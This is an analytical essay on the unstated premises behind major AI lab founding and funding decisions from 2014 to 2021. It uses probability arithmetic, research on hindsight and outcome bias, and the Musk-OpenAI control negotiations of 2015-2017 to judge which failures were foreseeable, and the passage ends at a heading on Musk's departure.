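# Hidden premises that failed in AI founding and funding decisions

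## Bets on a single argument and the premises they leave out

A few decisions did much to determine who builds the most advanced AI systems. In 2014 Demis Hassabis and his co-founders sold their London laboratory, DeepMind, to Google. In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit competitor to Google. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019 to raise capital. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff started Anthropic. The decision-makers mostly defended each choice with one short, explicit argument. Such decisions are *single-argument bets*, meaning they are large, hard to reverse, and justified mainly by one chain of reasoning. That reasoning often depends on a *hidden premise*, a claim that must be true for the conclusion to follow but that nobody stated or nobody tested.

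The founding of OpenAI is the clearest example, because the argument survives in an email. On the evening of 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". So he asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought it could hire many of the top fifty or so people in the field. The technology would belong to the world through some sort of non-profit, the staff would get start-up-like pay, and the project would support regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages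 from the record of Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders were concerned about Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before. Musk had tried to stop that sale and then hosted dinners on how to counter Google, according to his lawyers in the *First Amended Complaint* (2024). Testifying in April 2026, he traced OpenAI's origins to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over machines, Fortune (2026) reported. That July he said in an interview that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). These are a litigant's recollections, and the trial did not settle whether they are accurate. The jury found only that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's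 *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). But Musk's account of the motive for founding OpenAI matches what Altman wrote in 2015, before the lawsuit could have influenced either man's account.

Set out as numbered steps, Altman's reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Nobody can stop humanity from developing AI.
2. If AI is coming anyway, it is better that someone other than Google develops it first.
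3. A new lab could hire enough of the best researchers to get there first.
4. The lab could hold the technology for the world through a non-profit, while paying its staff like a start-up.
5. Therefore it would be good to start the lab.

This version is a little more definite than Altman's. He hedged the first step and phrased the conclusion as a question, and he claimed only that the project could hire many of the top people, not that it would win. But without something like step 3, his plan would not affect who gets there first. He also gave no reason for step 2 in May. He gave one in a longer email on 24 June, which the *First Amended Complaint* quotes. The lab would build general AI for "individual empowerment", which he described as "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest".

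Do the four steps deliver the conclusion? One way to check is to grant all of them, suppose that some further claim is false, and see whether the conclusion still stands. At least three further claims turn out to matter:

- The lab stays under the control of its founders, or of people who share their aims (the control premise).
- The lab's arrival does not speed up Google and the other developers (the rivals premise).
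- The lab's aims survive its need for money (the money premise).

The argument also assumes that the lab would stay under the control of people with better aims than Google's. The lab could hire its researchers and overtake Google, but by then be run by someone else whose aims are no better. Every stated step would have come true, and someone other than Google would have done it first, but the reason for wanting that result would be gone. Altman's stated worry in June was about how widely the power of AI would be spread, and replacing Google as the leader would not by itself spread that power more widely.

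The rivals premise concerns timing. Step 1 gives no date for AI's arrival, and the comparison in step 2 is easy to accept if one assumes the new lab won't change that date. But a well-funded competitor might lead Google to spend more and do less checking. The choice would then be between AI from Google at a later date and a race between Google and the new lab at an earlier one, and a person who accepts step 2 could still prefer to wait.

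The best researchers are expensive, and Altman was already proposing to pay them like start-up employees. Whoever funds the lab gains some influence over what it does, if only because the lab will want more money next year. If it has to sell products or take on investors to keep up with the leading labs, it acquires the same incentives that made Google a worrying owner of the technology.

Altman also assumed, among other things, that arriving first matters a great deal. But the premises about control, rivals and money come up again, in some form, in the later decisions.

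Altman had considered the control premise and the money premise, and he had an answer to each on paper. In the June email he proposed a board of five people to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. He also wanted the researchers' financial upside to be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. The certificate of incorporation that the founders filed that December states that the corporation "is not organized for the private gain of any person". But he offered no evidence that a board and a charter would hold up under pressure. Both premises therefore still count as hidden, because the definition covers untested claims as well as unstated ones. The rivals premise was also unstated, since neither email mentions how Google would respond.

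### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

A year before Altman's email, Holden Karnofsky had described this style of reasoning and its main weakness. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, where he was involved in one of the decisions discussed below. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he defines *sequence thinking* as making a decision based on a single model of the world. The decision-maker breaks the decision into key questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. The reasoning has the form "A, and B, and C … and N; therefore X." In *cluster thinking*, the decision-maker considers the same decision from several perspectives, works out what each implies, and weighs these conclusions against each other. Some of the perspectives may be crude, such as that a plan resembles others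 that went badly.

Both styles can take in the same facts, but they differ in how much influence an uncertain consideration can have. Karnofsky imagines a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research slightly improves the odds of eventual space colonisation. His sequence thinker cuts the estimate for the space charity by 95% for speculative inputs, then by 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts prefer the vaccination charity, and 95% because charities like the vaccination one have a better record. The estimate for the vaccination charity takes two cuts of 50%. Together, these cuts shrink the space estimate 8,000-fold and the vaccination estimate fourfold. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, and anyone who counts the possible inhabitants of other planets will easily reach such a figure.

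Because the calculation is so uncertain, a cluster thinker would treat it as one weak point in favour of space and let the firmer considerations decide. Karnofsky calls this "sandboxing". A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important. Weight depends on *robustness*, by which he means roughly the odds that a view would stay the same if one learned more.

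Altman's email is almost pure sequence thinking. A cluster thinker would have weighed his argument alongside several unrelated ones, such as how charities that compete with very large companies tend to fare, what informed critics of the plan said, and how often a race that one side enters for defensive reasons ends well. That may or may not have produced a better decision. Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking is better for choosing between given options, but he also thinks the world needs more sequence thinking than it has, because it generates unconventional ideas and makes its assumptions easier to inspect. Altman's email shows the second benefit, since readers can look for its missing premises only because he wrote down the others.

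### The arithmetic of a chain

Karnofsky's main complaint against sequence thinking is that a single missing or badly estimated parameter can ruin the result. His example is the economist Robin Hanson's argument for signing up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), which rests on ten propositions that Hanson thought were each 50 to 80% likely. If each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 11%. If the correct probability for one of them were one in 100,000, the total would fall to about one in 750,000, however carefully the other nine had been estimated.

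Less extreme figures make the same point. Suppose an argument has five premises and each has a probability of 0.8. Then the probability that all five hold is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Each premise taken alone looks like a safe assumption, and the chain fails two times out of three. To get the whole chain above even odds, each of the five would need a probability of at least 0.87. Now add one premise that the author forgot, with a probability of 0.3:

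0.33 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10.

Leaving a premise out can raise the estimated chance that a plan will succeed but can never lower it, because adding the premise back multiplies the estimate by a probability no greater than one. Errors in the stated premises might cancel out, with one guess too high and another too low, but omissions can only err towards overconfidence in the plan.

Whether a 10% chance is a good bet depends on the stakes. If success brings a gain *G* and failure a loss *L*, the bet is worth taking when the probability of success times *G* exceeds the probability of failure times *L*. If the probability of success is 0.33, the gain has to be more than about twice the loss, and if it is 0.10, more than nine times. Many start-ups meet this condition because investors lose only their money if the company fails, and the possible gain is very large. Altman's proposal differed because, if the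 rivals premise were false, the lab could leave the world worse off than if nobody had founded it, and the loss would fall on people who had not chosen to take the bet.

The figures above are illustrations, and two things can go wrong when people apply the method to real cases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes both in his account of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a middling probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination because Trump had to pass six stages at about 50% each. Trump passed the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

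What went wrong, on Yudkowsky's diagnosis, is mainly that the probabilities were not conditional. The correct formula for three premises is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Anyone estimating the probability of a later stage has to assume that all the earlier stages went well. A candidate who has won four rounds, for example, is stronger than he looked at the start. People find it hard to adjust enough for a surprise that has not happened yet.

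In Altman's argument, the adjustment could raise or lower the joint probability. Suppose the control premise and the money premise each have a probability of 0.5. A lab whose founders can keep control under pressure can probably also refuse an investor, so the probability of the money premise might rise to 0.8 given the control premise. The chance of both is then 0.40, compared with 0.25 if they were independent. For the rivals premise, the adjustment lowers the joint probability. Someone might put the general probability that Google would not react at 0.6, but if the new lab has hired the best people in the field, Google has strong reason to react, and the figure might drop to 0.3. If the probability of hiring them is 0.5, the chance that the lab hires them and Google does not react is 0.15 rather than 0.30.

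The other mistake is to forget that more than one argument may support a conclusion. Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives only the probability that one chain of premises holds. OpenAI might have been worth founding even if its founders lost control of it, perhaps because it trained many safety researchers who then went elsewhere. Suppose the chain has a probability of 0.10 and, if it fails, the decision still has a 0.20 probability of turning out well for some other reason. Then the probability that the decision turns out well is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28, nearly three times the chain's probability.

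The formula for multiplying the probabilities of an argument's stages is a theorem, so any fault must lie in the numbers people put into it. Jeff Kaufman, whose own cryonics estimate Yudkowsky had cited as an especially bad case, replied that his probabilities *were* conditional and that he had left out the alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more examples before anybody called the method a trap. A commenter in the same discussion recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had used it all the time. Kaufman seems to have the stronger argument, at least about whether to call the method a fallacy.

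But Yudkowsky also observes that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, which is hard to dismiss. Anyone reviewing an old decision faces the same temptation, since they can always think of one more thing that had to go right. The test applied to Altman's email offers some protection, because a claim belongs on the list only if the argument fails without it when everything else is granted.

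### Five decisions

The other four decisions rest on arguments about as short as Altman's, though the evidence of what the decision-makers were thinking is uneven. For DeepMind, it is mostly retrospective. Hassabis sold the company for about $500 million, the figure Fortune put to him in an interview, because he expected funding to decide the AI race, according to JBizNews' *Google's Nobel Prize-Winning AI Chief*, which reports on Sebastian Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine*. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had offered more, but over dinner he showed as much enthusiasm for virtual reality and 3D printing as for AI, and Hassabis wanted a buyer who saw AI as more important than other technologies. The founders also wanted safeguards, and Mustafa Suleyman was the keenest of them to press Google for an ethics and safety board, as a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography notes. This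 reconstruction was published twelve years after the sale, and a founder who received a very large sum may remember his reasons as loftier than they were.

Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant gave Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board, and he expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Of the five decisions, this one fits the definition of a single-argument bet least well, because a funder can decline to renew a grant, while founding a laboratory or selling one to Google is hard to reverse. The 2019 decision was a response to the cost of computing power. OpenAI (2024) says it realised in early 2017 that building general AI would take billions of dollars. To raise the money, it created a company in which investors could earn returns up to a fixed cap. The non-profit's board controlled the company, and any returns above the cap would go to the non-profit.

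Anthropic's founders argued in 2021 that powerful AI was coming regardless, and that it was better to have developers who cared about safety at the front than to leave that position to others. Altman had made the same argument in 2015, but with Google as the rival.

| Decision | Who decided | The argument in one line |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's sale to Google, 2014 | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, its founders | The race will come down to funding, and Google has the funds and takes AI seriously, so DeepMind should join Google. |
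| Founding of OpenAI, 2015 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others | Nobody can stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first, and a non-profit would hold it for everyone. |
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, 2017 | Holden Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy | OpenAI may build the AI that matters most, and a funder with a board seat can influence its approach to safety, so the grant is worth making. |
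| OpenAI's capped-profit company, 2019 | OpenAI's board and executives | The mission needs billions that donors will not give, so OpenAI should take investors, cap their returns and leave the non-profit in charge. |
| Founding of Anthropic, 2021 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Powerful AI is coming regardless, so people who put safety first should be among those building it. |

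## Telling a foreseeable failure from hindsight

Judging whether a premise failed requires first settling what the argument needed it to mean. A board may keep *formal control*, the legal right to dismiss a chief executive, but lack *effective control*, the ability to enforce a decision against resistance. It may be unable to enforce a dismissal, for example, because staff threaten to leave or investors object. Altman wanted a board that would decide how to use the technology, so his argument needed the board to have effective control. If the board keeps only the legal right, the control premise in his argument has failed.

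A premise *fails* when events contradict it in the form the argument needed and within the time it needed. It *holds in part* when the strict claim is false but enough of it is true to support a weaker conclusion. If OpenAI's arrival sped Google up by a month, the claim that it would not speed Google up at all would be false, but the case for founding OpenAI would be almost as strong. If it sped Google up by five years, the case would be much weaker. A premise is *undecided* when the evidence does not show whether it was true, and some premises may stay undecided permanently. Google might have spent more on AI after 2015 for reasons of its own, and nobody can observe a world without OpenAI to check.

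A decision can still be right when one of its premises fails, because the plan may succeed in a way the planners did not have in mind. The failure may also have been impossible to foresee, but this is hard to judge fairly because the people judging usually know how things turned out.

### What knowing the outcome does to a judge

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff describes three experiments on it. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups were each told that a different outcome had happened,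 so three of the four received false information.

People who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. Those who had read that the Gurkhas won gave them a 38% chance, compared with 21% among people who did not know the outcome. Across six versions of the experiment, people rated the reported outcome as more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also affected which facts people considered relevant. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this detail 5.8 out of 7 for relevance, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

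Such a shift is not always an error, since an outcome can teach people something about the forces at work. The other two experiments address that objection. In the second, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and those who knew an outcome credited the others with 8.7 points more foresight than did those who didn't. Anyone who now asks what Altman or Karnofsky should have expected is doing much the same task as these students.

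The bias also affects what people remember of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events on the trips. Weeks or months later, if they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A founder who recalls always having worried about something may be sincere but wrong, so a dated note is better evidence than an interview given ten years later.

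*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies of hindsight bias and found a small correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a similar difference of 0.39 standard deviations. It also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

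Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021) found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they combined all the comparisons. The bias is probably real, but it is modest and depends on the task, so it doesn't justify dismissing every claim that a failure was foreseeable.

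*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct past perspectives might work.

*Outcome bias* is the separate error of rating a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. It can arise even when everyone agrees on the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 American students 15 medical decisions to rate from −3 (inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. The students rated the choice at 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the gap was 0.70 points.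 Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not count, but those seven showed the bias too.

Baron and Hershey then tried a case in which the loser had made the better decision. Students imagined a partner who drew a card for them both from one of two decks, with red winning $20. One deck was ordinary and the other had an unknown mix. In one version, the partner drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is a bad one, but less sense after a red card. Yet of the 29 students whose partner won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one less willing. Of the 29 whose partner lost both, three became more willing and 12 less.

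A much larger replication found a bigger effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. The gap also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count. The study used a single scenario, but its participants were in much the same position as someone reading about OpenAI, who also sees only one ending of one story.

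Baron and Hershey point out, though, that a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision if the person judging it does not know what the decision-maker knew. The more complete the record of the decision, the less the result should count. Altman's 2015 emails show much of his reasoning, so later events should hardly affect a judgment of it. The evidence on DeepMind's sale is mostly retrospective, so the outcome has to count for more, which raises the risk of error.

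### Three grades of failure

One way to limit both biases is to grade each failure by documents and facts that existed on the day of the decision. Three grades cover the possibilities:

- A *warned failure* is one that someone predicted in writing before the decision, where the decision-makers saw the prediction or could easily have seen it.
- An *inferable failure* is one that nobody is known to have predicted, but which the incentives, or the record of similar cases then available, made likely.
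- A *hindsight-only failure* is one that no evidence reasonably available at the time made likely.

The first grade requires a dated warning and evidence that someone read it. A reply or a forwarded message proves that someone received the warning, as with the January 2016 email that passed a critique of openness on to OpenAI's founders. A warning in a publication that the decision-makers followed comes under "could easily have seen", but one that was never circulated does not. Ikani and Meyer (2022), in *The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy*, describe an assessment that anticipated key aspects of the Arab uprisings three years before they began. Few people in the European Union's institutions received it, and its title, *Worst case scenarios for the Narrower Middle East*, implied that such events were unlikely. Finding such a warning in an archive today doesn't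 show that the people it concerned had read it.

In *Beyond the binary*, Ikani (2025) uses public records to establish who warned whom, about what and when. She then assesses separately whether the analysis was accurate and timely, whether it reached the right people, and whether they were receptive. The same questions apply to decisions to found an organization or award a grant. The answers can differ between decision-makers. A founder who read a critique may have been warned of a failure that a colleague who had not read it could only have inferred.

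A sign of trouble is different from a warning, a distinction *How to warn* (Meyer and Otto, 2016) draws for violent conflicts. A lab's costs rising faster than its donations is a sign. A warning is a statement of what will happen as a result. Signs alone can support only the middle grade.

The middle grade depends mostly on a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases whose outcomes give a starting estimate. To be fair to the decision-makers, the class should include only cases whose outcomes they could have known when they decided. It should also be a class that someone would have chosen without knowing the result. This is hard because one case can fit several classes. OpenAI in 2015 was a non-profit, a research laboratory and a venture with several strong-willed founders, and each description suggests a different set of predecessors. A reviewer who knows that the founders later quarrelled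 will tend to choose the third. The estimate is more reliable if several reasonable classes support the same conclusion.

Decision-makers' own doubts also show that they could have foreseen a failure. Altman's plan for researchers' pay, for instance, came from a worry that money could distort the work. If a decision-maker went further and wrote that the premise would fail, that counts as a warning, even though it came from inside.

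It also matters whether a cheap check existed. A check is worth making when it costs less than the loss it could prevent multiplied by the probability of preventing it. A check with a 5% chance of preventing a $10 million mistake is worth up to $500,000, enough to pay for many calls to lawyers and former founders. If nobody made a cheap check, the excuse that nobody could have known is weaker, but the failure counts as inferable rather than a surprise only if the check would probably have revealed the problem.

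The hindsight-only grade is always provisional because it can rest only on an absence of evidence that the failure was foreseeable, and another lawsuit may uncover an email that provides that evidence. The grade also doesn't mean that the risk was zero. A premise with a 0.8 chance of holding will fail one time in five. A careful person would have allowed for that, but could not have said beforehand that it would fail this time.

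### Hard cases

Some warnings turn out to be right only because the critic predicts trouble for almost every venture. If a critic predicts trouble for 90% of the ventures that later fail and 80% of those that do not, a warning about a venture with a 50% chance of failure raises that estimate only to 53%. If a second critic predicts trouble for 60% of the failures and 10% of the successes, a warning about the same venture raises the estimate to 86%. After the failure, the two warnings may look equally prophetic. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark about the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal "is always crystal clear" after the event.

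The first critic's warning still makes the failure a warned one, because the definition requires only that someone made the prediction and someone read it. But the decision-makers deserve little blame unless the warning gave a reason they could have checked for themselves. Meyer notes in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that research on foreign policy concentrates on threats that governments under-reacted to, though over-reaction can do as much harm. Histories of technology companies have the same imbalance, because hardly anyone collects the warnings that did not come true.

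A warning can also predict the right result but the wrong cause. Suppose a critic had warned OpenAI's founders that they would lose control of the laboratory to the government, and they then lost it to an investor. The warning counts if acting on it would have prevented that loss, for example because the same safeguard would have worked against both dangers. But protection against a government takeover would probably not have stopped an investor, so the critic predicted a different failure, and the real one has to be judged on other evidence.

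The third difficulty arises when the decision-makers saw a risk and took it anyway. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who held that every real decision is a bet and should be judged on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". The bypass patient's death was a known risk, and the operation may still have been the right choice. So a decision can be right even if it led to a foreseen failure, provided that the possible gain justified the odds. But "we knew the risk" is easy to say afterwards, and Fischhoff's study of remembered forecasts is a reason to ask for a record from the time, preferably with a rough probability and some account of who would bear the loss. Unlike a patient who accepts a risk to his own life, the founders of an AI laboratory accept some risks on behalf of people they have not asked.

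### The arithmetic of repeated failure

Even a careful decision will often lose one of its premises. If five independent premises each have a 0.8 chance of holding, as in the earlier example of a chain, at least one will fail 67% of the time, so the people making the decision should expect a failure. If they were badly overconfident and each premise really had a 0.5 chance, at least one would fail 97% of the time. A failure in a single decision is therefore weak evidence of poor judgement, because it raises the odds of overconfidence relative to good judgement by a factor of only about 1.4.

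It is more telling when the *same* premise fails in one decision after another. Suppose five groups each bet that founders will keep control. If the premise has a 0.8 chance in each bet and the bets are independent, the chance of four or more failures is

5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0067,

or about one in 150. The table compares this with a premise whose true chance is 0.5.

| Failures in five independent bets | If the premise has a 0.8 chance | If it has a 0.5 chance |
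|---|---|---|
| At least one | 67% | 97% |
| At least two | 26% | 81% |
| At least three | 5.8% | 50% |
| At least four | 0.7% | 19% |
| All five | 0.03% | 3.1% |

Four or more failures are about 28 times more likely if the true chance was 0.5, so seeing that many would be strong evidence that people had been too confident in the premise.

However, the five AI decisions do not meet the conditions for this calculation because they are connected. Three of them concern OpenAI. OpenAI's founders were responding to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. The cost of computing power put pressure on all the laboratories, so one cause could make the same premise fail at several of them.

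Five failures with one cause are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Suppose there is a 10% chance that conditions turn hostile for everyone. The premise fails in each bet 90% of the time in hostile conditions and about 12% of the time in normal ones. It still has an 80% chance of holding in any one bet, but the chance of four or more failures in five bets is about 9%, compared with 0.7% if the bets were independent.

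The five decisions are also not a random sample. They are famous partly because of what went wrong in them, and a list chosen this way will contain a higher share of failures than bets in general.

The links between the decisions also affect the grades, because each group could learn from the decisions before its own. By 2021, Anthropic's founders could study how the arrangements at DeepMind and OpenAI were working out, so they might have been able to foresee a failure that nobody could have foreseen in 2014.

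## Keeping control as a founder or donor: Musk and OpenAI

The control premise was the first untested claim in Altman's argument to look doubtful. Like many founders and donors, Musk acted on a version of it, assuming that whoever starts or funds an organisation will continue to direct it. He co-founded and co-chaired OpenAI and gave it more money than anyone else. A little over two years after its launch, he left the board and had no further say in what it did.

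### One vote among several

The early plans gave Musk no more formal power than anybody else. In an email of 24 June 2015, Altman suggested a five-person board of himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied the same day, agreeing on everything.

By 20 November the plan was a Delaware non-profit with three directors: Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent researcher they were hiring from Google. The three would elect two outsiders by majority vote, so Altman and Sutskever could fill both seats against Musk's wishes. The bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk's criticism of this structure, in emails that OpenAI published in 2024, was about pay. He thought that combining a non-profit salary with Y Combinator stock muddied the staff's incentives, and he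 suggested an ordinary company with a non-profit alongside it.

Two days later Musk took on most of the financial risk. Greg Brockman, who was recruiting the first staff, had drafted an announcement with a figure of $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not, but asked for no extra votes in return.

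### What a donation buys

No contract can list every decision an organisation will face, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this right *residual rights of control* and treated it as the essence of ownership. A shareholder has a small part of it, because shareholders elect the directors who make the decisions. A donor to a non-profit has none, because a non-profit has no shares to give. Its directors make the decisions, and at OpenAI they also chose new directors.

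A donor who wants to keep control has to negotiate for it before giving the money. The donor can attach a written condition to the gift, reserve the right to appoint directors, or pay in instalments and threaten to stop. A condition protects only the purpose it names, and in the United States a state's attorney general usually enforces a charity's purpose. Appointing directors gives real control. Instalments give leverage, but only until the organisation finds another funder.

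Musk made quarterly donations to OpenAI and paid the rent on its offices, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Years later he described the money as though he had bought shares with it, using the names start-ups give to successive sales of stock. In a text message to Altman in October 2022, he complained that he had provided almost all of the "seed" and "A" funding and most of the "B" round, and Altman had to ask a colleague what he meant.

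Musk could have asked in 2015 for the right to appoint most of the board, the surest way for any one founder to keep control. But that would have put the technology under one man's control, which the founders had set out to prevent. Musk wrote in April 2016 that he and the others had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI.

### The for-profit talks of 2017

In the summer of 2017, the cost of computing led OpenAI's founders to discuss creating a for-profit company. Investing in the company would buy votes, so the founders had to decide who would get them.

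At the end of August, Shivon Zilis, who was a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, sent him a summary of what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. Their one fixed demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of a general AI. They could accept strong control by Musk for two or three years if there was a guarantee that power would be spread more widely afterwards. They would also give him more control if he put in more time, but not if he put in less. Musk replied within minutes that this was very annoying and that they should go and start a company.

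The talks went on anyway. A message between Brockman and Zilis on 4 September described Musk as "fairly non-negotiable" on owning 50 to 60% of the equity. On 13 September Musk set out his terms for the board in an email to Sutskever. His class of shares would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats elected by the ordinary shareholders. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but this would "change quickly" as the board grew to twelve members and probably sixteen. With sixteen members he would have 25% influence, which he called his minimum comfort level.

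| Plan | Musk's seats | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Governing group, June 2015 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Non-profit board, November 2015, at the start | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| The same board after electing two outsiders | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| For-profit board, September 2017, at the start | 4 of 7 | 57% |
| The same board with twelve members | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| The same board with sixteen members | 4 of 16 | 25% |

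Another of Musk's terms affected how the board would reach the last row, where his share looks modest. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, which on a board of seven meant six votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three between them, so the board could not grow past Musk's majority unless at least three of his own four appointees consented. The same rule covered removals, so any two directors could have blocked almost any change in the board's membership. This protected the other founders, but it also meant that Musk's appointees could still block changes when they held only 25% of the seats. Musk's control would have ended quickly only if he had wanted it to, and his email gave no date.

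Musk also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a company for this, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### The email of 20 September

Five days later Sutskever and Brockman backed out. They wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They had kept their concerns to themselves until then because they feared losing both men as partners.

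They first objected that Musk's terms did not match what he had told them. He had said that he did not want to control the final AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people). Yet he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They took this as evidence that absolute control was extremely important to him, and predicted that he would keep it as the company made real progress towards AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary".

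This could be true even if Musk was sincere. Suppose control of a company with a 1% chance of building AGI is worth one unit to the person who has it. When the chance reaches 50%, control is worth about fifty units. Yet breaking a promise to step back might not anger colleagues or damage the person's reputation any more than before. So a person can make the promise honestly in the first year and have an overwhelming reason to break it in the tenth.

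A binding contract could fix this by making the promise harder to break, and the guarantee that Brockman and Sutskever had asked for in August would have been one. Altman later testified that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant, so he had a motive to remember it this way, but his testimony is consistent with Musk's own email, which gave no date.

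Musk had apparently told the two men that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would be "much more important than any individual". A threat to leave is only as strong as the damage leaving would do. OpenAI had 55 staff in July 2017, and losing Sutskever might have crippled it. A much larger company with a working system could replace him, so he would lose his leverage just when he most needed it. This argument is sound for one person but doesn't cover everyone leaving together. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, employee protests brought him back within five days.

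Sutskever and Brockman were nearly as critical of themselves. They wrote that they had not seriously considered what success would mean because doing so had seemed "hubristic". They had also let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and had not pressed Musk about control because their equity seemed good enough. By their own account, money was part of the reason they left the premise untested.

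Later in the email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the talks because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve and what he would give up for it. They could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

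They did not follow these doubts very far. If intentions about control change as success approaches, that is as true of Altman as of Musk. In the email, they also credited the non-profit's success to having both men in it, with Altman as a counterbalance to Musk. But Altman needed a counterbalance too, and they were about to lose Musk, the only other person with comparable weight. In rejecting one hidden premise, they relied on another, that they could "create some other structure" in which nobody could become a dictator, and they did not say what that structure would be.

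### Musk's departure

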